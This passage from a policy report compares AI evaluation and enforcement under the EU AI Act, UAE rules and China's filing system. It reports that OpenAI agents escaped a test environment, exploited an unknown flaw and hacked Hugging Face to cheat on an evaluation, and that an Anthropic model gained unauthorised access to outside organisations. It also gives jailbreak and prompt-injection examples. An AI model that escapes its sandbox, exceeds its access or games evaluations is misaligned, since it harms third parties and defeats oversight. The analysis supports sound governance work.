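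A company might challenge such an order in court. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, and the Commission's task under the Act was only to work out the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. The Commission could reply that a power to withdraw a model would be of little use if it always came too late. That is a convincing policy argument for models with open weights, but the court would have to decide whether the law supports it.

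Timing is a more practical obstacle, because officials who first see the test results on launch day can't use them to stop the launch. They would have to learn of the danger earlier, through a dialogue, an information request or the company's own announcements. OpenAI gave nearly four weeks' public warning about GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, but the law doesn't require other developers to do the same.

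### The Hugging Face intrusion

The hardest test of these rules so far involved a model that OpenAI had not released. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a significant security breach by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the breach came from its own agents. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

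Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that models in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and used a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software to reach the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the evaluation.

#### Which duties applied?

If Sol, OpenAI's flagship model, was on the EU market by then, Article 55 applied to it in full. As a signatory, OpenAI had also agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

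The AI Act may not apply to the unreleased model, which The Next Web reports OpenAI identified as the model mainly responsible. The Next Web takes the view that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers make a related argument, that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research.

The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act uses to mean planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory. That exception is a poor fit here because OpenAI had planned an internal test, even though the test went wrong and led to an attack on another company's live systems.

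The Commission's better argument is that the duties apply throughout a systemic-risk model's life, but the recital supporting it has less legal force than the article containing the research exemption. The lawyers probably have the stronger case if an incident involves only an unreleased model in a test, at least until a court rules otherwise. In July, Sol's involvement gave the AI Office a firmer basis for asking questions.

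The duty to report is weakest while a laboratory is still testing its newest model, which is usually its most capable and the one it understands least. Legislators could close much of this gap by requiring incident reports for any model that a company has notified to the Commission, whether or not the model has been released.

The intrusion happened in July, before the power to fine providers began on 2 August. OpenAI could also object to a fine for what it did before that date, although its defence would be weaker if a breach continued afterwards.

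#### How the AI Office found out

Bastians and Herbosch report that OpenAI informed the AI Office itself, as does Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. But Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. Yicai reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

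The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI's report arrived at about the same time as its public statement or later. Either way, the AI Office depended on companies to tell it about the attack. Hugging Face's security was good enough to detect the attack, but a smaller victim might have missed it.

### The first four months of enforcement

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models.

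Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how laboratories protect their models from theft, whether by people or by an AI. They also covered how much access laboratories give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some companies received no such request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission.

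More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Most of the difference is probably because far fewer companies have the most advanced models, but it also means that most of this first effort had little to do with severe risks.

If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. Article 101 doesn't require the second request, so the Commission seems to have chosen a gentler procedure than the law requires, which is reasonable for a first round.

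#### Incidents that OpenAI did and did not report

In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had not received a formal report.

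In another case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported this incident either, but according to The Next Web, the Commission confirmed that it had. OpenAI may have filed the report between the two statements. It is unclear which duty the report was meant to satisfy, since nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm.

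Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly. The Act gives that reading some support because it defines the term by the harm caused. But the narrow reading is bad for oversight, because developers then report only the worst cases to the AI Office, which has to rely on outsiders for warning signs. Earlier that month, the Commission had cautioned developers to take incident reporting seriously.

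#### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic had its own incident over the summer, when one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin, relaying a Euronews report of 14 October, writes that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, it asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

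The Commission questioned both companies again in November. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Signatories are supposed to disclose such changes in the model report, so the question suggests either that the model reports lacked detail or that officials wanted to check them.

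By early December, the Commission had not publicly announced an evaluation under Article 92, a request to change or withdraw a model, or a fine. Four months is too short to call this a failure, especially since information requests are the usual first step and fines require a long procedure. But OpenAI and Anthropic have now each had to explain serious incidents more than once. If their answers are still inadequate, the AI Office has grounds for an evaluation.

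### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Stan reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in July. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If 15 companies have systemic-risk models, the upper end of what the Code's drafters expected, the unit has 2.4 people per company to read model reports, follow up incidents, answer questions and run any tests.

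That is probably enough to read the main documents and spot an answer that makes no sense, but it is not enough to evaluate several leading models at once. The Code suggests that a developer's own evaluators may need 20 business days for a single type of risk.

The implementing regulation lets the AI Office hire independent experts through an open call, a standing list or ordinary public procurement. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This protects against obvious conflicts of interest, but it may also rule out some of the best testers, because they often work for the laboratories. The regulation doesn't ban experts with such contracts, so officials have some room to choose experience over perfect independence.

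The scientific panel is a second source of expertise. Its members serve two-year terms and have backgrounds that include frontier AI and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in academia. Members can raise alerts and ask the Commission to request information from a provider. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. Its members can advise well on what to test, but most have other jobs and can't replace full-time staff.

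Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened three channels for outsiders: one for complaints from the public, one for reports from whistleblowers, and one for companies that build on somebody else's model. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful, because employees can know about a failed test or a hidden incident months before anyone outside the company, and the AI Office needs few resources to listen to them.

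None of this fully solves the problem of checking what developers report. Uuk describes an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. Verification should come first, because a company that disputes a fine will attack the evidence behind it, and the AI Office will be in a weak position if all its evidence came from the company.

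## What the UAE requires, tests and certifies

The EU has detailed duties for developers but few officials to check what developers report. The UAE, by contrast, has a national laboratory for testing AI systems but no general law requiring private developers to submit models to it. The UAE's binding rules on AI apply mainly to the government's own use of it. Private companies operate under security policies, data protection law, their customers' demands and their own voluntary commitments.

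| Who | Main instrument | Check before use | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bodies and those doing government work for them | Decree-law of December 2026 | Assess and classify the risks, and confirm that the system suits the task | Yes, but detailed rules are still to come |
| Operators of critical infrastructure | Cyber Security Council policies | Security controls, testing and validation | Partly; the status of the AI policy is unclear |
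| Other organisations | The council's AI policy | The same controls | Unclear |
| Companies in the DIFC | Regulation 10 | Data protection rules for autonomous systems | Yes, where personal data are involved |
| Anyone seeking the certification mark | National AI Test and Validation Lab | Tests in six areas | No known requirement |
| G42 | Its own safety framework | Tests of biological and cyber capabilities | Only by its own promise |

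### Federal bodies

The UAE's clearest duty to check an AI system before use comes from a federal decree-law that local media reported on 8 December 2026. It allows federal bodies to use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions, without requiring amendments to each law that gives them those functions. The government will need this permission soon. According to Al Amir, the Cabinet reviewed plans in November to give all users of government services an AI assistant called Mira from March 2027.

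A federal body must itself assess and classify a system's risks before and during use, and confirm that the system suits the function, procedure or service. The fullest account, Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026), adds that these steps should match the type of use and the level of risk. The Cabinet's general rules will cover how to evaluate systems and who is responsible for supervising them. Until the Cabinet issues them, two ministries could put the same system in different risk classes.

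#### Official decisions and human review

AI may not exercise a federal body's discretionary powers, though it may analyse a case and recommend a decision. For example, if a rule entitles anyone with valid insurance and no unpaid fines to renew a permit, an AI system could probably apply it, because doing so takes no judgement. An official has to decide whether a charity's work serves the public interest, because that requires judgement.

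This ban depends on officials making their own judgments. An official who approves 300 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day spends about a minute and a half on each, so in practice the AI system makes most of the decisions.

The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) summarises the law as requiring human review of AI-generated decisions, recommendations and procedures. A person doesn't necessarily have to check each one in advance. Al Bayan explains that the review can take different forms and must be proportionate to the use, the risk and the system's autonomy. Any express prohibition on automated decisions in another law still applies.

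The form of review makes a large difference. If a system handles 10,000 permit renewals a month and wrongly rejects 1% of them, 100 people are affected. An official who checks 200 cases at random has about an 87% chance of finding at least one wrong rejection and learning that the system has a fault. But the official will find only about two wrong rejections on average, so most of the people affected will still have no permit.

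They would have to appeal, and the decree-law helps them do so. If AI played a material role in preparing a decision with legal effects on someone, the federal body must tell that person, subject to confidentiality and security. TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities* notes that existing rights to complain, object and appeal still apply.

#### Uses outside the law

The decree-law also covers committees of federal bodies and outsiders entrusted with government work, so a ministry can't avoid it by hiring a contractor. The Cabinet may extend the rules to some professions that federal bodies regulate. Otherwise, the law exempts private companies' own use of AI and use in free zones.

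It also exempts any use limited to generating content, analysing information or making suggestions, as long as the system can't independently choose a course of action or carry out procedures through other tools. Mira would be exempt if it only answered questions about permits, but would be covered if it could decide what to do about an application and renew the permit itself.

This exemption saves ministries from assessing every tool that drafts letters. It also seems to exempt a chatbot that recommends refusing an application, even if the official always follows its advice. The applicant could then suffer the same harm as if the refusal were automated, but without the protections that apply to automated refusals.

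Even for a covered system, the assessment concerns its use in government. A ministry may find that a model renews permits accurately and protects applicants' data without checking whether it could help someone write malware. The developer only has to supply the evidence its contract with the ministry requires.

### Critical infrastructure and other organisations

The UAE Cyber Security Council's AI policy is broader than the decree-law but less clear about who must follow it. The official summary, *National Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, groups the policy's minimum requirements under governance, infrastructure and applications, algorithms, operational safety, attacks on AI, and monitoring and response.

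The summary doesn't sort the controls by stage, but several clearly belong before deployment:

- identifying the system's risks and checking its suppliers
- building security into the model's design and controlling access to its training data
- developing and testing applications securely
- planning human oversight of critical decisions
- testing and validating the system for reliability

Others apply mainly once the system is running, such as installing security patches, watching for attacks and investigating breaches. Organisations are also expected to monitor and test their defences continuously, so passing one test before launch would not be enough.

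The word "requirements" suggests an obligation, but the summary doesn't specify who must comply, who checks or what penalty applies. Operators of critical infrastructure have more reason to treat the policy as binding, because the UAE Cyber Security Council's separate *Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Policy* sets baseline security requirements for them and provides for "assurance and enforcement mechanisms". Those requirements would presumably apply to an AI system that helps run a power grid, as they do to the grid's other computers.

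For other companies, the best evidence is indirect. In October 2025, the FSRA, which regulates financial firms in the Abu Dhabi Global Market, told them about several new and updated council policies. FSRA's *Updates to the National Cyber Security Policies* (2025) states that following the policies "is not mandatory". It mentions policies on incident response, information sharing, security operations centres and cloud security, but not the AI policy. It would be odd if only the AI policy bound these firms automatically, but the notice doesn't rule that out.

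The same notice shows how a regulator can give force to a voluntary policy. The FSRA's rulebook has required firms to have an incident response plan since 31 January 2026, and the FSRA recommends the council's plan as a guide to writing one. A regulator could likewise require banks to test their AI systems and point them to the council's AI policy for the method.

### Dubai and the financial free zones

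The Dubai Electronic Security Center launched the emirate's own AI security policy in September 2024 to increase confidence in AI, encourage its growth and reduce security risks, according to w.media's *Dubai Electronic Security Center launches Dubai AI Security Policy* (2024). Digital Watch's *Dubai to introduce AI security policy* lists three priorities: data integrity, protection of critical infrastructure and ethical use. It describes the policy as setting guidelines and best practices, which sounds more like advice than a condition for launching a product. Neither report identifies the organisations that must comply or mentions a test that a model must pass.

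According to CMS, the Dubai AI Seal is meant to protect buyers from irrelevant suppliers and "AI-washing" (exaggerating how much a product uses AI). The seal is evidence that a company is a genuine AI business, but it is poor evidence that the company's model is safe.

Regulation 10, the DIFC's rule on autonomous systems, is binding and covers private companies that the federal decree-law leaves out. Managing IP's *AI regulation in the UAE* notes that the DIFC made such systems part of its data protection law. A bank there that uses an AI agent to screen loan applicants has to consider the regulation before launch, because the agent handles applicants' personal data. Compliance would show whether the bank is treating that data lawfully, but not how good the underlying model is at finding security flaws.

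### The National AI Test and Validation Lab

The Cyber Security Council, Cisco and Open Innovation AI, working with the technology company Emircom, announced the National AI Test and Validation Lab on 4 May 2026. The lab offers tests to government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies in sectors such as finance, health and energy. UAE-based developers can also use it before releasing a product.

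The council governs the lab, and private companies supply its technology. Cisco provides secure networks and a testing product called AI Defense. Open Innovation AI provides security-testing software and a program that manages the computing work, which runs on Nvidia chips.

#### What the lab tests

The lab assesses systems in six areas, which Open Innovation AI listed in the launch announcement. The announcement doesn't describe individual tests, so the examples in the last column are illustrations.

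| Area | What the lab looks for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model security | Lack of robustness or safety | A small change in wording produces a harmful answer |
| Threat defence | Prompt injection and jailbreaks | A hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant forward private files |
| Data integrity | Data leaks and privacy risks | A model reveals a customer's address |
| Supply-chain security | Tampering with models or weights | Somebody has replaced the weights with an altered copy |
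| Agent autonomy | Risks from an agent's use of tools | An agent told to tidy a database deletes it |
| Regulatory compliance | Breaches of UAE rules on AI, cloud services and cybersecurity | A ministry's system stores data on an unapproved server |

A hospital or bank would want to know about all of these failures before installing a system, but the list is less useful for judging severe risks. Jailbreak tests, which use prompts to get round a model's safeguards, show how easily an attacker could reach a dangerous capability but not how dangerous it is. Tests of agents' tool use come closest to addressing loss of control. "Model security" is broad enough to include tests related to weapons or cyberattacks, but neither appears in the announcement.

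The lab also aims to assess systems against four sets of outside guidance:

- **ISO 42001** is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.
- **MITRE ATLAS** is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.
- **NIST AI RMF** is a voluntary American framework for managing AI risks.
- **OWASP frameworks** list common security weaknesses in language-model applications and agents.

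These cover what testers should look for but don't provide a score above which a model is safe, so the lab has to set its own pass marks. Small differences can matter. If a model blocks 98% of jailbreak attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If it blocks 99.9%, the chance falls to about 10%.

#### What the mark proves

A system that passes receives a national certification mark, which the founders say will give regulators, operators and citizens "clear assurance" that it is secure. The announcement doesn't include the pass criteria, any test results or the name of a certified system, so a buyer can't tell from the mark alone how many jailbreak attempts a chatbot resisted.

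The founders cite no law that makes the mark compulsory, and news accounts of the decree-law don't mention the lab. The Cabinet could still require the mark for government systems when it writes the detailed rules. A ministry might also ask for it in a tender, so suppliers would need to check each contract. Mohamed Al-Kuwaiti, who chairs the council, wants the lab to ensure that all AI models and agents used across the UAE economy are secure. Voluntary testing is unlikely to achieve that, because developers that expect to fail can choose not to be tested.

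Most of what is public about the lab comes from its founders. They say it is already operating, but describe several features as aims, including automatic checks against UAE policies. They also call its assessments independent. The lab is independent of the developers that submit systems, but two of the companies behind it sell AI security products. For example, a developer that already uses Cisco's AI Defense may have fixed the weaknesses that the lab's copy looks for. The council could reduce this problem by publishing the test methods and having people without a commercial interest check a sample of the results.

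#### Capacity

The lab aims to analyse tens of thousands of AI agents a year. Abed Benaichouche, chief executive of Open Innovation AI, expects "tens to hundreds of thousands". To analyse 50,000 in a year of 250 working days, the lab would have to finish 200 each working day.

Software would have to do nearly all of that work. Automated testing is good for repeating thousands of known attacks on similar customer-service agents, and it makes retesting after an update practical, but it is a poor way to discover what a new and very capable model can do. The UAE lab would process 4,000 agents in the 20 business days that the EU's Code suggests for evaluating a single severe risk.

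Benaichouche argues that securing AI "cannot be a one-time exercise" because models change and new attacks appear every week. The lab's software can test systems continuously, but the announcement doesn't explain whether the mark expires or what happens to it when a developer changes the model. Without a rule on expiry or changes, an agent could keep its mark after receiving new tools that the lab never tested it with.

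### What UAE developers promise

The framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, gives more attention to severe risks. Two non-profits, METR and SaferAI, helped G42 develop it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the framework at length and lists twelve companies that had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025. G42 is the only one from the UAE.

#### G42's thresholds and tests

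G42 sets thresholds for two kinds of dangerous capability. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or help design new weapons that could do much more damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks "against unsecured or secured targets" and cause critical damage.

The framework therefore covers less than the EU's Code, which also includes loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company's launch statement (G42) also describes a threshold for autonomous decision-making, but its website (G42) lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible additions. The two existing thresholds are also hard to measure. Testers could reasonably disagree about whether an attack is "powerful", and the thresholds would need to be more precise to meet the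 Code's expectations.

G42 starts testing with public and in-house benchmarks. If its model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below the danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. For example, if the other model scores 70 on a test of hacking skills and a careful evaluation has found it well short of the threshold, a G42 model that scores 65 can skip the in-depth tests.

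This saves work. It also avoids a problem with DeepSeek's tiers, which move whenever someone publishes a stronger open model, because G42 has to compare its model with one that is below a fixed level of danger. The shortcut can still fail if the benchmark misses an important skill. For example, a model that is worse at hacking overall might be better at the step attackers find hardest.

If the early tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, G42 studies it in depth, using elicitation methods such as fine-tuning and better prompts. It may also test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. This is sensible, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Arabic.

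#### Conditions for release

The safeguards that protect the released product from misuse become stricter as capabilities increase, as do those that protect the weights and sensitive data from theft.

| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special measures | No special measures; open release possible |
| 2 | A determined user can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Theft by criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups is highly unlikely |
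| 3 | Resists sophisticated attempts at misuse | Resists concerted attempts with state support |
| 4 | Resists concerted attempts with state support | Resists concerted attempts with state support |

If G42 can't achieve the required protection against misuse, it must restrict the model's release. If it can't protect the weights well enough, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. The second promise is stronger, because "restrict" could mean either cancelling the release or offering the model to selected customers.

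Levels 3 and 4 of G42's protection against theft are worded almost identically, so it is hard to tell what extra security Level 4 would add. Once a model reaches an existing threshold, G42 must define a more advanced one, with stronger safeguards such as those in Level 3. It may need to do so soon, given how quickly cyber capabilities improved in 2026.

A governance board of company officials reviews G42's most capable models and investigates possible breaches. It proposes changes to the framework, and the company's executive leadership committee approves them. G42 has promised annual external reviews and a transparency report. These could show outsiders whether the company follows its own rules, which no UAE authority has a stated duty to check.

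G42's framework does fairly well compared with other companies' frameworks, though all the scores were low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it 24% overall, third of twelve behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The median was 18% and the highest score was 34%. G42's framework did best on governance (38%) and worst on identifying risks (17%), which fits its short list of dangers. The paper discloses that SaferAI contributed to writing G42's framework.

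#### Falcon and K2

Two other Abu Dhabi institutions release well-known open-weight models. The Technology Innovation Institute makes Falcon, and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence makes K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi models. Neither institution is on METR's list, but the list covers companies, so the university's absence means less.

The institute's absence is more significant because it had promised to publish a policy. Both it and G42 made that promise by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR's list suggests that G42 had kept the promise by the end of 2025 and the institute had not. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask what safety tests Falcon's developers ran before each release, although the missing policy doesn't prove that they skipped any.

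### US chip-export terms

The American government has some influence over the UAE's largest AI projects because their data centres depend on American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. In its announcement, the department did not mention tests of the models that G42 would train or run on the chips.

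Terms like these are mainly meant to keep the chips and their computing power away from people the US doesn't want to have them. Guards and access controls also make it harder to steal any weights stored at a data centre, but they don't show what a model can do. If each of the 35,000 chips sustained 10^15 operations a second, G42 could train a model with as much compute as Model A in about six days. It could meet every security condition and still know very little about the model's dangerous capabilities. Export licences are usually confidential, so the full terms may go further than the announcement.

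### Is flexible assurance enough?

The UAE's approach has advantages for the systems that most organisations use. A bank's AI agent and a hospital's can fail in different ways, and their regulators know which failures matter most. The lab can add a test for a new attack within days, while changing a law can take years. The EU has already postponed its rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that only installs other people's models also has little need for a month-long study of whether those models could help make a pathogen.

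But this approach relies on customers and sector regulators to ask for evidence, and neither has much reason to ask about severe risks. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its clients' data, but it gains almost nothing by paying to find out whether the model could help somebody attack a hospital in another country. A developer that offers a free chatbot to the public or publishes its model's weights may have no large customer to ask for evidence. The UAE does not require private developers to assess severe risks before doing either.

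Foreign law closes only part of this gap. A UAE company can avoid the AI Act's duties by keeping its model off the EU market, although harm from the model could still reach Europe.

The UAE could keep its flexible rules for ordinary systems and require the few developers whose models approach the international frontier to assess severe risks and report the results to an authority before release. The burden would be small because few UAE organisations train such models, and G42 has already written thresholds that the government could improve on. Finding people to check the results would be harder. The lab would need specialists in biology and cyberattack with enough time to study one model for weeks, which is very different work from scanning 200 agents a day.

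## One model taken through all three processes

Suppose a company in Shanghai is developing Model A. It wants to launch a chatbot in China, the EU and the UAE on 1 December 2027, and to publish the model's weights in March 2028. Training will take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company signs the Code of Practice, although no major Chinese developer has done so yet.

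### The launch schedule

The Chinese filing is the slowest step. It can take about six months, so the company has to apply by 31 May, and it needs most of May for the safety assessment that goes with the application.

The tests for severe risks should come before that, in April, even though the AI Office doesn't need the results until launch day. Developers usually remedy a dangerous capability with more training, which changes the model. If the company found the danger in October, Chinese officials would have spent months examining a model it no longer planned to release. The company would have to repeat the Chinese assessment and ask whether its filing was still valid.

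The company needs 52 days for the main training run and about a month for fine-tuning before April. Training therefore starts on 4 January 2027, and the company should notify the European Commission before then.

| Date | What the company does | Who or what can stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2026 | Gets ethics approval and settles the training plan | Its ethics committee, or outside experts if the project counts as high-risk |
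| By 28 December | Notifies the European Commission | Nobody needs to approve the notification |
| 4 January–25 February 2027 | Trains the model; finishes its safety framework by 25 January and sends it to the AI Office by 1 February | Faulty chips or a failed run |
| 5–30 April | Tests for severe risks, with outside evaluators | A dangerous result, or a shortage of qualified evaluators |
| May | Carries out the Chinese safety assessment | A failed test or missing data records |
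| 31 May | Applies to the CAC's Shanghai office and starts the algorithm filing | Local officials, then the central CAC |
| September–October | Has the UAE laboratory test the chatbot, if it wants the certification mark | The laboratory can refuse the mark but not the launch |
| November | Retests the final version and decides whether its risks are acceptable | The company's own risk limits |
| 1 December | Sends the model report and launches the chatbot | The European Commission, by urgent order |

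Only the CAC and the European Commission could stop the public launch, the CAC by withholding a filing number and the Commission by urgent order. The company should plan to finish the model report before 1 December, in line with the deadline described in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and not rely on the Code's allowance for late reports.

Extra rounds of testing in China are the most likely cause of delay. If officials sent the model back twice and each round took three weeks, the Chinese launch would move to 12 January 2028. The company could still launch elsewhere on time. But if it had retrained the model to satisfy the CAC, it would have to run two versions or check the new one against its European assessment.

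A quick decision would be of limited help. If Shanghai took two months, the average that Beijing reports, the company would have its number by August. For the next four months, it would have to repeat the Chinese tests after any important improvement to the model.

In the UAE, Model A's customers could cause more delay than the authorities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that the country's strongest evaluation duties are in the central bank's guidance, under which licensed financial institutions need qualified outsiders to review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. A bank in Dubai therefore might not be able to use Model A on launch day. A federal ministry would have to assess the system itself, and Al Amir reports that the Cabinet may add special controls for particular bodies or sectors. None of these rules would delay a free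 chatbot for the public.

#### Publishing the weights

The company plans to publish the weights on Wednesday 15 March 2028. In the EU, it has to judge the risks again, because its November decision assumed that it could filter requests and close suspicious accounts. This time it can't count on those safeguards. From 7 February to 3 March, evaluators train the model to stop refusing and then measure what it can do. The company uses the results to make a new decision and update the model report before the release.

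China requires no filing for publication, but the company has to check Model A against the commerce ministry's list of controlled technologies, especially the entry on finding software vulnerabilities. The UAE has no AI-specific check at this stage.

The 15-week gap gives the company time to learn from the chatbot. If users find a way round its refusals in January, the company can study what they got the model to do. It should be much more willing to postpone this release than the first one, because it can take a chatbot offline within minutes but can't withdraw weights once they are published.

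### The three processes side by side

The table compares China's filing, the EU's process for a company that has signed the Code, and the UAE laboratory's voluntary tests.

| | China | European Union | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public service that could sway opinion | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | The developer's choice or a customer's demand |
| Harms tested | Unlawful and harmful content | Four severe risks, plus others the developer identifies | Weak security, data leaks and unsafe use of tools |
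| Who tests | The developer, then officials | The developer and outside evaluators | The national laboratory |
| Pass criterion | At least 90% acceptable answers, plus limits on refusals | The developer's own risk limits, with a safety margin | Not published |
| Document produced | Assessment report, then a filing number | Safety framework and model report | Certification mark |
| Authority's role before release | Tests the service and can withhold the number | Receives documents and can ask questions; can block a release in urgent cases | No approval needed for private companies |
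| Publicity of results | Names of filed services, without scores | List of systemic-risk models; evidence is confidential | A mark, with no published scores |
| Duty to retest | After any important update | When the case for release no longer holds; at least every six months for the most capable models | No published rule |

The pass criterion affects how hard a developer looks for problems. In China the pass mark is fixed, so a company can't argue that a score of 88% should pass, but it also gains nothing in the filing by searching for dangers that aren't on the list. The EU process gives a conscientious company a reason to search widely, because it must identify further risks and explain how it looked for them, though a less conscientious one can set generous limits and hope the AI Office doesn't object.

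The authorities also learn different things. Chinese officials use the chatbot themselves, so they don't have to trust the company's account of its answers. European officials receive much more information about the model's abilities, but mostly in the company's own words. They can investigate if they doubt it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which does not cover China, found evaluation bodies in 11 of the 20 jurisdictions. Of these bodies, only the European AI Office could act on its findings.

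The public would learn very little from any of the three processes. By launch day, Model A could have a filing number, a place on the Commission's list and a certification mark. A customer could easily mistake these for three independent findings that the model is safe, but the place on the list only means that the EU considers the model powerful enough to need watching.

### What work the developer can reuse

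The company can reuse much of its raw evidence but none of its approvals. For example, China asks for licences and contracts for the training data, while the EU asks for a copyright policy and a public summary of the sources. One well-kept database of training data records could supply both, but the company would still have to draw the samples that the Chinese standard requires.

**Test sets** can be only partly reused in other jurisdictions. The main Chinese question bank must include at least 1,130 questions on specified risks. About 730 of them concern discrimination, commercial violations, other people's rights and specialised services such as medicine. A hospital or bank in Dubai could use many of these after translating them and checking them against local law. The other 400 include questions on terrorism and pornography, which are relevant everywhere, and political questions, which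 mostly can't be reused. None of the 1,130 would test whether the model could carry out a cyberattack.

**Red-team findings** transfer well between the three processes. If a tester in April gets Model A to ignore its safety training by hiding a request in a poem, the company can try the same trick with Chinese political questions and with private customer data, which could improve all three sets of results. But for the EU assessment, the testers also have to establish how much damage the model's answer could do.

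**Security audits** overlap as well. A review of the company's code is useful for the Chinese assessment, for protecting the weights under the Code and for the UAE laboratory's supply-chain tests. The company would still need to inspect each set of servers, because an audit in Shanghai can't show whether a copy of the weights is unprotected in a data centre in Frankfurt.

The Code's safety chapter (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) states that signatories "need not duplicate assessments" that are still appropriate to the model's risks. The company should therefore be able to reuse a good cyber test, whoever first asked for it, but it couldn't submit a Chinese filing number instead of a test.

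The UAE laboratory is independent of the company, which could include the laboratory's results in its model report. But in its announcement, Open Innovation AI mentions no tests of weapons knowledge or offensive hacking, so the company would still need a specialist as the EU's outside evaluator for the severe risks.

### Three failures

#### Politically forbidden answers

Suppose Model A discusses political subjects that China bans. It gives forbidden answers to 30% of the questions in the standard's "core values" group and handles everything else perfectly.

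The main Chinese test might miss this. If the bank had 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 400 from that group, the model would give 120 bad answers and score 94%. The refusal test would be much more likely to catch the problem. At least 160 of the 500 questions that the model should refuse come from the same group. If the model answered 48 of those, its refusal rate would be about 90%, below the required 95%. Officials would probably notice too, since they care most about content and choose their own questions.

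An accurate answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests would probably not come up in the EU process, because it isn't a fault under the AI Act. None of the UAE laboratory's six announced areas covers political opinions either, although the country's criminal law still applies to what a chatbot publishes.

Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, describes China's review as deeply tied to information control and the American tests as concentrated on national security and cybersecurity. He notes that officials in both countries want to see powerful models earlier because acting after release may be too late. He warns that such a review can turn into a licensing system unless the law limits it to defined risks and sets deadlines and rights of appeal. China's filing process has no deadline and no formal refusal that a company could appeal.

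#### Breaking into a well-defended network

Now suppose Model A can break into a company's network without help, but succeeds in only one attempt in ten. The EU process is the most likely to reveal this because every signatory has to assess cyber offence and try to draw out the model's full ability. Detection would still depend on how many times the testers tried. Five independent attempts would give them a 41% chance of seeing at least one break-in, and 30 would give them about a 96% chance.

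The company might then launch the chatbot with strong blocks on hacking requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and cancel the open release. It would not have that choice if it had already published the weights.

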